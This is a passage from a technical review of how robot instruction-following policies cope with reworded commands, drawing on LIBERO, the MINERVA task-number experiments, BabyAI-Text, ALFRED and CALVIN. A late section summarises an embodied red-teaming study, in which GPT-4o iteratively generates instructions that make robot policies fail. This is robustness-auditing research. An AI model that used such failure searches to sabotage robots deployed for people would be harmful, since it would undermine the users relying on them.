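The experiments support the general idea. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on a real arm with two objects, each with its own camera angle and instruction. When they asked for one object from the other's angle, the policy tended to go for the wrong one and succeeded only 20% of the time. After they added demonstrations of a third object filmed from both angles, the shortcut disappeared and success rose to 75%. More variety doesn't always help. In LIBERO-Spatial, they increased the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each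 task its own angle, and success on new pairings of task and angle dropped to zero.

They present the link between these controlled tests and Open X-Embodiment as a hypothesis and acknowledge that they haven't identified which shortcuts policies learn from the full collection. They suggest that such policies favour images over text because the instructions in different parts of the collection resemble each other more than the images do, and networks may learn the larger differences first.

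These results concern camera angles, and applying them to wording takes an extra step. Both problems come from factors that never vary separately in the data, but a camera angle is a misleading cue because it has nothing to do with the task. The word "stove" is relevant to the task, so a policy that relies on it has learned something true but incomplete, since no demonstration called the stove by another name.

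### What pretraining adds, and what fine-tuning may undo

The loss doesn't determine how the network responds to new sentences, so the response depends heavily on the network's initial weights. A pretrained language model tends to give similar embeddings, or vectors, to sentences with similar uses, and "hob" and "stove" occur in similar contexts. If small changes in the vector cause only small changes in the robot's movement, "turn on the hob" should produce roughly the same movement as "turn on the stove", even if no demonstration uses the word "hob".

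Early evidence suggests that this can work. In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (2020), agents that used the pretrained model BERT as their text encoder learned from template commands in a simulated room. They then followed instructions from people at well above chance without further training.

Sentences with similar vectors can describe different tasks, as CALVIN's confusion of red and blue blocks suggests. "Put the bowl on the stove" and "put the bowl on the plate" differ by one word and may well have similar vectors, so training has to make the policy respond sharply to a small difference. A vector for "put the bowl on the hob" might lie close to both, and ten training sentences do little to determine which of the two tasks the policy will match it to.

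Fine-tuning may also change the vectors. The loss has no term that keeps "hob" near "stove", and the same weights process every sentence, so adjusting them to fit ten sentences can change the vectors for others. The evidence on how much this happens is mixed.

*Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) compares the internal vectors for object names in two vision-language models and in OpenVLA. In a two-dimensional plot, the vectors for three kinds of object form separate clusters in the vision-language models but overlap heavily in OpenVLA. Such plots can distort distances, and OpenVLA's robot training covered far more than ten sentences, so the overlap is at most evidence about robot training in general. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) is closer to the case of narrow wording. It measures how well π0's action representations match the instruction over 30,000 steps of fine-tuning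 on LIBERO. The match was better in successful episodes than in failed ones, but this is a correlation, and the paper says only that fine-tuning on actions "may erode" the structure from pretraining.

By contrast, *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) finds that the word vectors at the input of π0.5 barely differ from those of the vision-language model it came from. Their average cosine similarity is 0.95, where 1 means the same direction, and about 99% of words are still closest to their own original vector. These findings are compatible because the input vectors can stay nearly the same while later layers, which combine them into the meaning of a sentence, change more.

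Researchers also disagree about the cause. Xu and colleagues attribute it to an imbalance in the data, where one sentence accompanies every frame of a demonstration. *Actions as Language* (2025) attributes it to the mismatch between web data and robot data, and describes the robot's movements in words before fine-tuning. The resulting model could follow instructions in several languages. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) reports better results on varied instructions without adding any to the training data, though its method also changes how the model outputs actions. Both results suggest a policy can keep some of its pretrained knowledge of language even when its robot data are narrow.

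Protecting the pretrained model isn't enough to prevent this. Kim and colleagues compared the usual π0.5 with a version in which they froze the vision-language model and trained only the action network, which produces movements. If damage to the pretrained model were the whole problem, the frozen version should have coped better with rewording, but it fell from 78.6% on the training instructions to 39.1% on paraphrases, while the usual version fell from 97.6% to 71.4%. Kim and colleagues still suspect that fine-tuning on little data degrades pretrained meanings. But the frozen version's action network also had to learn what to do with sentence vectors from a small set of fixed instructions, so the argument from the loss applies to it as well. Even if the vector for "hob" stays close to the one for "stove", the action network may not have learned to treat them alike.

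## Can the instruction be replaced by a task number without loss?

If a policy uses the instruction only to pick a task from a list, the task's number should work just as well. Researchers can check this by training a task-number policy, which receives the number instead of the sentence. The number often enters the network as a one-hot code, a list of zeros with a single 1 whose position gives the number.

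In LIBERO's standard suites, each task has one sentence, so a task number carries the same information and the lowest possible training loss is the same with either. A network might still learn more easily from one than from the other, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

### MINERVA: a table of 40 tasks

Sendai and colleagues ran the experiment in September 2026 on all four suites. Their policy, MINERVA, has no language encoder and no pretrained parts. Instead of an instruction, it uses a table of 40 learned vectors, one per task. A small image network processes the views from two cameras, and the task's vector adjusts its features so that the network can pick out different parts of the same scene for different tasks. A second network receives the image features, the task's vector and readings of the robot's position, and outputs the next 16 movements.

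One model learned all 40 tasks from 1,693 demonstrations. The researchers then shrank it until it stopped working well. With 0.54 million parameters, it still succeeded in 95.1% of 2,000 episodes. The reported success rate for π0.5, which is more than 7,000 times as large, is 97.5%.

| Policy | Parameters | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINERVA | 0.54 million | 94.4% | 99.6% | 96.4% | 89.8% | 95.1% |
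| MINERVA | 0.99 million | 97.0% | 99.8% | 97.4% | 92.8% | 96.75% |
| MINERVA | 9.66 million | 98.4% | 99.0% | 98.4% | 94.0% | 97.45% |
| π0.5 | 4.1 billion | 97.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% | 97.5% |

The two evaluations differ. The π0.5 figure comes from the makers of LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, who ran only 400 episodes, so sampling alone gives it a standard error of about 0.8 points. MINERVA's average also moves by about a point when the researchers retrain it with another random seed. But the largest MINERVA model uses no more language than the smallest, and it practically matches π0.5, so the smallest model's shortfall comes mostly from its size. Most of that shortfall is on the longer tasks, where performance drops first when models have fewer than a quarter of a million parameters. A version with 0.24 million still scored 95.2% on LIBERO-Spatial but only 73.0% on LIBERO-Long.

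The approach also worked on a longer list of tasks. A version with about a million parameters reached 94.6% success on 89 of the LIBERO-90 tasks (the dataset has no demonstrations for the remaining one). Sendai and colleagues gave each distinct sentence a number, so tasks with the same sentence also share a number. Success was 93.6% on those tasks and 95.1% on the rest. The policy could evidently use the scene to tell apart tasks that share a number, though these figures come from one training run with ten episodes per task.

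A policy can fail even when a number identifies its task perfectly. When MINERVA planned 8 movements at a time instead of 16, success on LIBERO-Goal fell from about 97% to between 86% and 89%, while LIBERO-Long was unaffected. The researchers suggest that a policy with such short plans wavers between tasks that begin in the same scene. In a policy that received sentences, the same wavering could easily be mistaken for a failure to understand the instruction.

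### Changing nothing but the numbers

MINERVA's score doesn't show how much the model relies on the task number, because in some suites the scene alone identifies the task. To test this, Sendai and colleagues kept the weights of the trained 0.99-million-parameter version fixed and changed only which number went with each task. When they rotated the numbers within each suite, so that every task had another task's number, average success fell from 96.75% to 6.5%. When they gave every task the first number in its suite, average success fell to 16.2%.

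In the second test, a policy that used only the task number would succeed on one task in ten. MINERVA scored 10.0% on LIBERO-Spatial, 10.0% on LIBERO-Goal and 8.8% on LIBERO-Long, but 36% on LIBERO-Object. In the first test, such a policy would score zero. The 6.5% success rate in that test, which the researchers describe as close to chance, is better explained by the policy sometimes following the scene instead of the wrong number. Nearly all of that success comes from LIBERO-Object, at 22%, while the other three suites average a little over 1%. Success is probably higher on LIBERO-Object because each of its tasks has its own arrangement of surrounding objects, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* points out, so the layout predicts the target.

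The near-total failure on LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Long is more surprising, because the scene is usually enough to identify the task there, as the *LangForce* model trained without instructions showed. MINERVA came to depend on the number anyway, much as SmolVLA came to depend on instructions it hardly needed. If performance collapses when the number is changed, the number controls the policy's behaviour, but the policy may still have had another way to identify the task.

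Sendai and colleagues also tested MINERVA on LIBERO-Plus, a collection of 10,030 altered versions of the 40 tasks, some of which have reworded instructions. MINERVA can't receive a sentence, so the researchers matched each reworded instruction to its original task and supplied that task's number. Success was 96.7% for the two smaller MINERVA models and 99.2% for one with 4.89 million parameters, which is no worse than on the original tasks. This was to be expected, since neither the number nor the scene had changed, and the researchers use these results as an unaltered baseline. The difficulty of a paraphrase lies entirely in matching it to the right task, which the researchers did for the policy.

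MINERVA is unaffected by rewording, but not necessarily by other changes. Under altered lighting, the three versions succeeded between 1.1% and 6.5% of the time.

### The first comparison on LIBERO

When Liu and colleagues introduced LIBERO in 2023, they tested replacing its sentences with task numbers. They compared sentence vectors from pretrained BERT, CLIP and GPT-2 models with a Task-ID embedding, which they produced by feeding a string such as "Task 5" into BERT. This differs from a one-hot code because BERT may well give "Task 5" and "Task 6" similar vectors, which the policy then has to distinguish.

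The robot learned the ten LIBERO-Long tasks one after another, and the scores measure how well it learned in sequence, not its final success rate. Forward transfer is the average success on a task at checkpoints during its own training. Forgetting (the paper's "negative backward transfer") is the average drop in success on a task as the robot learns later ones, so lower is better. The overall score averages success during and after a task's training.

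| Input | Forward transfer | Forgetting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| CLIP | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| GPT-2 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Task-ID | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the four embeddings, and took this as a reason to look for encoders that make better use of what the sentences mean. But LIBERO-Long is a poor test for a difference, because the scene alone identifies most of its tasks. A policy can do well there even if the embeddings distinguish the tasks poorly.

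How the task is encoded matters more when the scene reveals less about which task to do. *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* (2026) reports that policies with a frozen language encoder often completed the wrong task on LIBERO-Goal, and that a version of CLIP with further training worked substantially better. On LIBERO-90, *DISC* (2026), a method that generates a policy's weights from the instruction, reached 94.3% with the encoder T5-small, 88.9% with CLIP and 81.2% with BERT. The paper's hypothesis is that T5's pretraining gives its vectors a richer linguistic structure. MINERVA's result is weak evidence against this, because it reached 94.6% on nearly the same tasks with a table of vectors that started with no linguistic structure. T5's vectors may just be easier to tell apart. But DISC and MINERVA differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

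### One code per task or one code per wording?

Outside LIBERO, sentences have done better than one-hot codes in some comparisons and worse in others. The result depends largely on how the researchers assigned the codes. If each task has one code, all paraphrases of a request share it, so someone has already identified them as the same task. If each wording has its own code, the policy must learn every wording separately, and a new sentence has a code that never occurred in training.

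*BC-Z* (2022) compared sentences with one-hot codes, which assign one code to each task. On 21 training tasks, a robot policy did about as well with codes as with sentences, succeeding 42% of the time on average with codes and 40% with sentences. On 28 tasks that were absent from training, it succeeded 32% of the time with sentences. There is no corresponding figure for codes because the policy has not learned a code for a new task.

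A 2019 study seemed to show that task numbers fail even on known tasks. In *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues trained agents by trial and error to push coloured balls into arrangements that an instruction described. They reworded 600 instructions to get more than 10,000. For comparison, they trained an agent on task numbers in the form of one-hot codes, giving each of the 600 instructions 1, 4, 10 or 20 codes and choosing among them at random. With few codes, this agent did as well as the language agent or better. Its performance fell quickly as the number of codes grew, while the language agent improved with more wordings.

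The extra codes stood for extra wordings of the same 600 instructions. Twenty codes for one instruction are as unrelated to each other as codes for 20 different instructions, so the network has to learn the same behaviour 20 times, each time from a twentieth of the experience. A policy with one number per instruction would have stayed in the condition where one-hot codes did well. The experiment is therefore evidence against giving each wording its own number, but has little bearing on whether each task can have one.

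In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues found an advantage of sentences. They compressed each sentence into a vector from which a network could reconstruct it exactly. This kept all the information but no longer presented the separate words in order. Agents given these vectors completed about 6 instructions per episode, against 21.5 for agents given the words. The researchers then removed from training every instruction with "red" in its first half. On the removed instructions, agents given the words still completed 8.1 per episode, against 0.8 for agents given the vectors. When many tasks share parts, an agent that receives the words can reuse what it has learned about each part, which a list of task numbers does not help it do.

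In *Natural Language-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Inside-out Task Language Development and Translation*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2023) used the same simulated balls. Each of their 80 tasks is to move one of five balls to one side of another, and each task can be worded using 18 sentence patterns. They trained policies on up to nine patterns and tested them on the other nine. Their one-hot baseline had a separate code for every sentence, including the test sentences. Two other baselines processed the sentences with BERT.

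| Policy's input | Trained on 1 pattern | Trained on 5 patterns | Trained on 9 patterns | Tested on 9 new patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot code | 98.2% | 91.8% | 86.5% | 47.6% |
| BERT, continuous vector | 95.3% | 63.1% | 60.7% | 54.0% |
| BERT, binary vector | 82.0% | 60.9% | 64.0% | 64.2% |
| TALAR | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 78.3% |

With a single pattern, each task has only one sentence and therefore one code, and the one-hot policy beat both policies that used BERT. As the number of patterns grew, it kept its lead on the training sentences and lost it only on new ones. The design makes some loss on new sentences unavoidable because their codes never occurred in training, and 47.6% is, if anything, high for such codes. Pang and colleagues describe the encoding as a three-dimensional array in which each sentence has a position, so codes for the same task may have shared part of their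 position.

TALAR, their own method, first learns to translate sentences into short binary codes, giving all wordings of a task nearly the same code, and then trains the policy on those codes. The policy was almost perfect on the training sentence patterns but dropped to 78.3% on new ones. Since new patterns don't change the tasks, the drop must come from the translation. The compact codes were the best input for the policy, but producing the right code from an unfamiliar sentence remained hard.

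*LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared sentences with one-hot codes for four pretrained encoders on two simulated benchmarks. FrankaKitchen has five tasks with one fixed sentence each, so each code stood for one task. The MetaWorld data consist of random robot movements with 2,311 different descriptions, each with its own code. The MetaWorld test used six short instructions such as "close drawer".

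| Encoder | FrankaKitchen, sentence | FrankaKitchen, one-hot | MetaWorld, sentence | MetaWorld, one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIV | 29.3% | 17.6% | 30.6% | 26.1% |
| CLIP | 22.0% | 14.8% | 19.4% | 28.6% |
| VIP with DistilBERT | 18.0% | 15.6% | 24.2% | 28.3% |
| R3M with DistilBERT | 18.7% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 18.1% |

Sentences did better than codes on FrankaKitchen, where a task number carries the same information, but codes did better in three of four cases on MetaWorld, where each code stood for a wording. This is the reverse of what one would expect from how the codes were assigned. Ma and colleagues point out that many MetaWorld descriptions string several instructions together, as in "close drawer turn faucet right push black mug right". They suspect that the language encoders gave these descriptions vectors that were too similar, while one-hot codes kept them distinct.

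For FrankaKitchen, they suggest that language supplies useful context. But the five sentences are the same in training and testing, so the context contains no information about the correct action that the task number lacks. The advantage of language must come from easier learning or from chance. Standard deviations across the three training runs were as high as 11 points. The policy also received the five-digit task code joined to a much longer image vector, so the code could easily have had little influence. MINERVA's task vector, by contrast, acts on the image processing.

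A September 2026 comparison has the largest gap in favour of sentences, but it is also the hardest to interpret. In *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 18 RoboCasa tasks with 50 paraphrases per task and tested them on ten further paraphrases, changing only the language input. The policy succeeded 11.3% of the time with no language input, 37.4% with a one-hot code, 47.8% with BERT and 55.6% with NeoBERT, the best encoder. Much larger language models did no better than NeoBERT.

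Sun and colleagues don't state whether each code stood for a task or a wording, and 37.4% is odd in either case. If each of the 900 training paraphrases had its own code, the codes for the test paraphrases would have been new to the policy, and it should have done little better than without language. If each task had one code, the code would have identified the task exactly, even for paraphrases that weren't in the training data. The policy should then have done at least as well as with NeoBERT, because the researchers drew the paraphrases at random, so the wording gave no further information about the movement. In that case, the 18-point gap would reflect how easily the network could use the two kinds of input. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

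The gap between 11.3% and 55.6% arises because NeoBERT's vectors let the policy recognise many paraphrases that were absent from its training. This result doesn't establish whether sentences are more useful than task numbers.

### What a successful replacement proves

MINERVA shows that a policy can score between 95% and 97.5% on standard LIBERO without ever receiving a word, so a score in that range is not evidence that a policy understands instructions. Sendai and colleagues add that gains above about 97% are unlikely to measure the abilities people build large models for.

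They also conclude that instructions on standard LIBERO mainly select among memorised tasks. This is well supported as a description of what the benchmark requires, but it doesn't establish how π0.5 or any other VLA works. They tested task numbers only on MINERVA, and policies with the same score can respond quite differently to new sentences. To find out how a particular policy uses language, researchers have to change the sentences it receives, for instance by giving it a paraphrase or another task's instruction.

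A policy that performs better with sentences than with task numbers doesn't necessarily understand the sentences. They may have been easier to learn from, or the researchers may have given a separate number to each wording rather than to each task.

The result for LIBERO does not carry over to the other three benchmarks. CALVIN's 34 tasks would fit in a table as easily as LIBERO's 40, but CALVIN tests whether a policy can match new wordings to tasks, and supplying the task number would do that matching for it. In ALFRED, numbering the 2,685 combinations of parameters would leave out the directions that people wrote for particular demonstrations. BabyAI's full language has far too many instructions to list in a table.

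## Do agents trained on BabyAI, ALFRED and CALVIN follow free-form wording?

Agents trained on BabyAI, ALFRED and CALVIN follow some new wording, but less reliably than the wording they are used to. How much their performance drops depends on which words change and on whether the agent contains a language model trained on ordinary text. Most of the experiments date from 2020 to 2024 and used networks that are small by current standards, so the success rates are out of date. Comparisons within each experiment are still useful if the agent was competent with the usual wording, since an agent that rarely opens a drawer when asked in the usual words will rarely open it when asked in other words.

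### BabyAI: new nouns, new action names, new layouts

The original BabyAI agents learned a 31-word vocabulary from scratch, so there was little point in testing them on words outside it. The question became more interesting when researchers used pretrained language models as agents. Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) turned BabyAI into a text game called BabyAI-Text in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent, the 780-million-parameter language model Flan-T5, reads a list of possible actions, its goal, and a description of what is in view, such as "You see a yellow box 2 steps left". At each step, it computes the probability of each action's name as a continuation of the text and samples an action from those probabilities.

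They trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and receives a reward when it reaches the goal. Its success rate rose from 11% to 89% of episodes after 1.5 million steps on a mix of tasks, and they then replaced some of the words.

| What changed | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 89% |
| Nouns | "key" becomes "chair" | 87% |
| Colour words | "red" becomes "vermillion" | 87% |
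| Nouns and colour words | "red key" becomes "faze dax" | 88% |
| Names of actions | "go forward" becomes "move ahead" | 12% |
| Agent acts at random | | 15% |

(For the invented words, the paper's main text describes a drop of 13%, but its table of results has almost none.)

The first few rows are good evidence against the idea that the agent only recognises whole training sentences. No training goal mentioned a faze dax, so such an agent would have failed. But Carta and colleagues replaced the words in both the goal and the scene description. An agent told to go to the faze dax also reads that there is a faze dax two steps to the left, so it can find the object by matching the words, without having to connect "vermillion" with "red". A robot with a camera can't do this, because its images don't come with labels. The equivalent test in BabyAI-Text would ask for "the sphere" while the description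 still mentions a ball.

The result for action names is more surprising. The researchers used a pair such as "drop" and "release" only if Flan-T5 classed the two as synonymous when asked, yet the trained agent did no better than chance with the synonyms. Carta and colleagues point out that the untrained model did even worse with them, at 1 or 2%, and infer that learning some words also helped with their synonyms. This is weak evidence, because random actions scored 15% and the agent's own 12% had a margin of 12 points.

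A likely explanation, as with behaviour cloning, is that training adjusted the probability of "turn left" in each situation, but nothing in training required the same adjustment to "rotate left". In another run, the researchers swapped the effects of "turn left" and "turn right" before training, and the agent learned the task about as fast as usual. Rewards can evidently teach an agent to use a word for whatever effect it has in the game, including the opposite of its normal one.

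The agent's success rate fell as more of the text was changed to French. On the simplest task, going to an object, it succeeded in about 81% of episodes in English, 15% with only the action names in French, and 2% with everything in French. Random actions succeed 30% of the time on this task, so the agent did worse than random in both French conditions.

Carta and colleagues also compared two word orders that BabyAI's grammar allows. The agent succeeded on 22% of tasks worded like "pick up the blue ball then go to the red box" and 17% of those worded like "go to the red box after you pick up the blue ball". The margins of error overlap, and the agent had seen both forms in training without mastering either, so the comparison provides little evidence about how the agent handles paraphrase.

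Most policies in this field learn from demonstrations instead of rewards, and Carta and colleagues briefly compared the two methods. When objects had invented names, a copy of Flan-T5 trained to imitate BabyAI's scripted bot fell from 73% to 63%, while the agent trained by reinforcement learning fell from 82% to 74%. They describe the reinforcement learning agent as less affected, but the 10-point and 8-point drops are hard to tell apart because the imitator's scores are uncertain by several points.

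Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, presented the same information to agents in four layouts: labelled lines, the same lines in a different order, sections between tags as in an XML file, and a running paragraph. The goal kept its usual form, such as "go to the purple box". When they trained an agent on the labelled lines alone and tested it on the tagged version, success in BabyAI-Text fell by more than 30%. Averaged over the four layouts, the 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 succeeded 41% of the time without training, 63% after training on one layout and 85% after training on all four.

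They found the same problem in a text game about tidying a house, where they also tried a larger model. LLaMA with 7 billion parameters scored 90% on its training layout and between 72% and 79% on the other three. In the models' internal vectors for this game, two prompts in the same layout had a similarity of about 0.99 even when their contents differed, while the same content in two layouts had a similarity of roughly 0.4 to 0.55. These figures were nearly the same before training, so training didn't cause the models to group prompts by layout. It may have taught them how to respond to prompts in one layout and changed little about how they handle the others.

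To counter this, Aissi and colleagues added a loss term that pulls together the vectors of prompts with the same content. In the tidying game, the 780-million-parameter model trained with this term succeeded 86% of the time on a fifth layout that no model had trained on, compared with 80% for the version trained on four layouts in the ordinary way.

Both studies show that training on fixed text can make an agent sensitive to harmless changes in that text. Neither study changed only the goal sentence, such as by asking the agent to "walk over to" the ball.

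### From template commands to requests typed by people

An older experiment is closer to what a new robot owner would face. In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, Hill and colleagues trained agents on templated commands and tested them on commands people typed in their own words. The experiment used a simulated 3D room rather than one of the three benchmarks, but the training language was at least as narrow as BabyAI's. Every command had the form "Put a [object] on the [place]", with ten objects and two places, a bed and a tray. The commands used 19 different words in total.

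To collect the test instructions, the researchers showed people a room with one red object and a white bed or tray. They asked each person to tell somebody, without mentioning the colours, to put the red thing on the white thing. The replies contained 180 different words. One person wrote "Keep the cup in atub", and another called a toy train a tractor.

Some agents processed text with a transformer that started with random weights, and others used the pretrained BERT. The researchers kept BERT's weights fixed because they expected further training to overfit it to the template. They also trained some agents on text with artificial typing errors, replacing one character in a hundred with one from a neighbouring key.

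| Text encoder | Template commands | Synonyms for both nouns | Typed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained from scratch | 98% | 10% | 42% |
| The same, with typing errors in training | 97% | 13% | 56% |
| BERT, with its word vectors averaged | 99% | 57% | 49% |
| BERT, with a trained layer combining words and images | 99% | 47% | 43% |
| The same, with typing errors in training | 98% | 70% | 70% |
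| Random placement | 17% | 17% | 17% |

All the trained agents were nearly perfect on the template instructions, but their performance differed widely on other wording. When both nouns were replaced with synonyms, the transformer trained from scratch did worse than an agent that put random objects in random places.

Pretraining accounts for most of the improvement on synonyms but not on typed requests. On typed requests, BERT without typing errors in training was hardly better than the transformer trained from scratch, and in some versions it was worse than that transformer trained with typing errors. The best result came from using BERT and including typing errors in training. People's requests differ from a template in spelling as well as vocabulary, and a list of correctly spelled synonyms covers only vocabulary.

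The best agent succeeded 70% of the time, while five people given the same kind of typed instructions succeeded 69% of the time. Some instructions named the wrong object and others were ambiguous, so the agent had little room to improve on this test.

The researchers also trained agents to find one of two objects, using the template "Find a [object]" with 80 different nouns. With BERT, success fell from 93% on the template to 76% on people's own descriptions. Without pretraining, it fell from about 90% to between 61% and 66%. Random choice gives 50%, and people scored 75%. Some of the descriptions happened to match the template exactly, which makes the test a little easier.

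The putting task has only 20 possible commands, so an agent could pass it with a broad key. But the result shows that training on a template doesn't always give an agent a narrow key. A frozen text encoder and some spelling noise were enough to prevent that, at least with 20 tasks.

### ALFRED: people wrote the training sentences too

ALFRED differs because people wrote its directives for both training and testing, so its standard test already includes free-form wording. An agent that recognised only exact training sentences would fail on many test directives.

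The training data also discourage a policy from identifying a task by one exact word, because two workers may call the same cloth a "rag" and a "towel". A policy that fetched the cloth for "towel" but something else for "rag" would have a higher loss. LIBERO's standard suites have no pairs of sentences that word the same task differently.

What the early results lacked was competence. The 2019 agents completed so few whole tasks that further rewording could hardly have reduced their scores.

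Later systems did much better by recovering the parameters behind each sentence. In *FILM* (2021), Min, Chaplot and colleagues used BERT-based classifiers to identify which of the seven task types a directive described and to fill in its arguments, such as the object to move and where to put it. The type and arguments determine a list of subtasks, and separate modules map the room and search for the objects. FILM completed 24.5% of the test tasks in unfamiliar rooms when given only the goal sentence, and 26.5% when also given the step-by-step instructions.

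FILM explicitly maps many wordings to the same task type and arguments, which a policy might otherwise do internally. After that step, the wording has no effect. This is more flexible than a list of training tasks, because the classifiers can combine a type with arguments that never occurred together in training. But FILM would still classify a request to fold the towel as one of its seven types, because the classifier has no other outputs. The small gain from the step-by-step instructions suggests that FILM didn't need most of what people wrote about the route.

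*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) pairs ALFRED's chores with a text game and trains agents on goals generated from templates. When the researchers replaced those goals with human-written ones, the success rate, already low, fell by more than half. The human goals contained many verbs and nouns that the templates lacked. Agents thus had a problem with wording on much the same chores as ALFRED's once templates replaced human-written training sentences.

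In *ALFRED-L* (2022), Akula, Gella and colleagues altered ALFRED's instructions to call for a different sequence of steps. Existing models adapted poorly and tended to visit objects in the order usual in the training data. Because the changes altered the correct behaviour, they weren't paraphrases. The results revealed a dependence on ALFRED's narrow range of task structures rather than on familiar words.

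### CALVIN: new sentences and unusual sentences

CALVIN's standard test also uses sentences that are absent from its training data, so a good score on it is some evidence of transfer to new wording. Wu, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing Large-Scale Video Generative Pre-Training for Visual Robot Manipulation*, added a test with another set of unseen instructions. They compared their own policy, GR-1, with two earlier robot policies, HULC and RT-1, and with MT-R3M, a baseline with a pretrained image encoder. They had first trained GR-1 to predict the next frames of 800,000 short video clips with descriptions.

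The main score is the average number of tasks, out of five, that a policy completes in a row.

| Policy | First instruction: standard | First instruction: further unseen wording | Tasks in a row: standard | Tasks in a row: further unseen wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR-1 | 94.9% | 76.4% | 4.21 | 2.17 |
| HULC | 88.9% | 71.5% | 3.06 | 1.82 |
| RT-1 | 84.4% | 49.4% | 2.45 | 0.86 |
| MT-R3M | 75.2% | 51.2% | 2.08 | 0.92 |

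All four policies lost between 17 and 35 points on the first instruction. The standard sentences weren't training instructions either, so this drop isn't strictly the loss from paraphrasing training instructions. The policies coped with one set of new sentences and did much worse on another, so unseen instructions vary widely in difficulty.

The average number of tasks makes the loss look larger than it is for a single request. If a policy succeeds on each instruction with probability p, independently of the others, the expected number of tasks in a row is

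p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵

This gives about 4.2 for p = 0.94 and 2.1 for p = 0.73, close to GR-1's two scores. A drop of 21 percentage points in the success rate on each instruction is therefore enough to halve the score.

The standard score is a poor predictor of which policy will handle reworded instructions best. HULC and RT-1 are less than 5 points apart on the first instruction in its standard wording and 22 points apart when it is reworded. RT-1 is well ahead of MT-R3M on the standard test and slightly behind it on the reworded one. The policies use different text encoders, and HULC also trained on the 99% of CALVIN's recordings that have no labels, so we can't tell from the table which difference explains the results.

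GR-1 did worse with new wording than at a new desk, while HULC did worse at the new desk. When Wu and colleagues kept the standard sentences but tested on a desk that was absent from training, GR-1 completed an average of 3.06 tasks in a row. HULC completed only 0.67, compared with 1.82 when it was given new wording at a familiar desk.

### Searching for instructions that fail

In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) looked for instructions that a robot should be able to follow but doesn't, instead of collecting paraphrases and averaging the results. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI vision-language model, a picture of the CALVIN desk and a bare task name such as "open_drawer", and asked it for ten challenging ways to request the task. They ran the robot on each instruction, then showed GPT-4o the ones that had failed and asked for more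 like them, for up to three rounds.

Their main subject was 3D-Diffuser, a policy with about 200 million parameters that receives its instructions through the pretrained encoder CLIP.

| Instructions | Success of 3D-Diffuser on CALVIN |
|---|---|
| CALVIN's own | 90% (92% elsewhere in the paper) |
| GPT-4o's rewordings of CALVIN's own | 66.9% |
| Instructions from the search | 53% |

The middle row gives the best estimate of how much ordinary paraphrasing lowers the success rate, at 23 to 25 points. The last row is lower because the search selects for failure, so it doesn't estimate the success rate a typical user would get.

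The policy never opened the drawer when told to "Grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself", and it closed the drawer in about 1% of attempts when told to check for obstructions first. Karnik and colleagues suggest several causes, including rare words, adverbs and requests with more than one step. They also state that CALVIN has no multi-step instructions, but its sentences include "grasp the door handle, then slide the door to the left".

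Other failures come from faulty instructions. For the task of pushing a block into the drawer, one generated instruction is to identify the drawer "and open it fully", which is a different task. For turning off the light bulb, another is to press the button. In CALVIN a switch controls the bulb and the button controls a separate LED, so a robot that followed this instruction would score zero. "Find the light source and suppress its glow" could refer to either light. GPT-4o was prompted to write instructions that describe the task correctly, but a search that favours failures will also tend to favour such mistakes.

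The researchers found that instructions chosen to make 3D-Diffuser fail also lowered GR-1's success, and they infer that the two policies share a weakness. They may be right, but any policy would fail if the instruction described the wrong task. The simple rewordings are better evidence on this point. GR-1 handled them better than 3D-Diffuser did, which the researchers attribute to the more varied language in GR-1's video training.

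Karnik and colleagues ran the same experiment on RLBench, another simulated benchmark, whose 18 tasks have three to six template instructions each. 3D-Diffuser scored 79% on the benchmark's own instructions and 3% on GPT-4o's, even without the rounds of refinement. They suspect that the human sentences in CALVIN made the policy more robust than RLBench's templates did. The large difference between the CALVIN and RLBench results fits that explanation, but it isn't conclusive because the benchmarks also have different tasks and demonstrations.

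### Why the standard CALVIN score can keep rising

Standard scores have continued to improve. *GR-2* (2024), the successor to GR-1, raised the average from 4.21 tasks in a row to 4.64. *FLOWER* (2025) reports 93.4% of the maximum, which is 4.67. Neither number implies a similar improvement on unusual wording, because a policy has to do two things to succeed:

P(success) = P(selects the right task) × P(completes it, having selected it)

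This assumes that a policy never completes the right task by accident after selecting the wrong one. The wording mainly affects the first factor. For a strong policy, that factor may already be close to 1 on the standard sentences, so nearly all further progress has to come from the second, through better grasping, vision or memory of what the arm has just done.

GR-1 succeeded on about 94% of standard instructions and 73% of reworded ones. If it carried out the selected task equally well in both cases, rewording multiplied its chance of selecting the right task by 0.73 / 0.94 ≈ 0.78. If a later policy handled wording no better but always completed the task it selected, it would score close to 5 on the standard instructions and about 2.5 on the reworded ones. This is only an illustration, since a strange instruction might also make a policy's movements worse.

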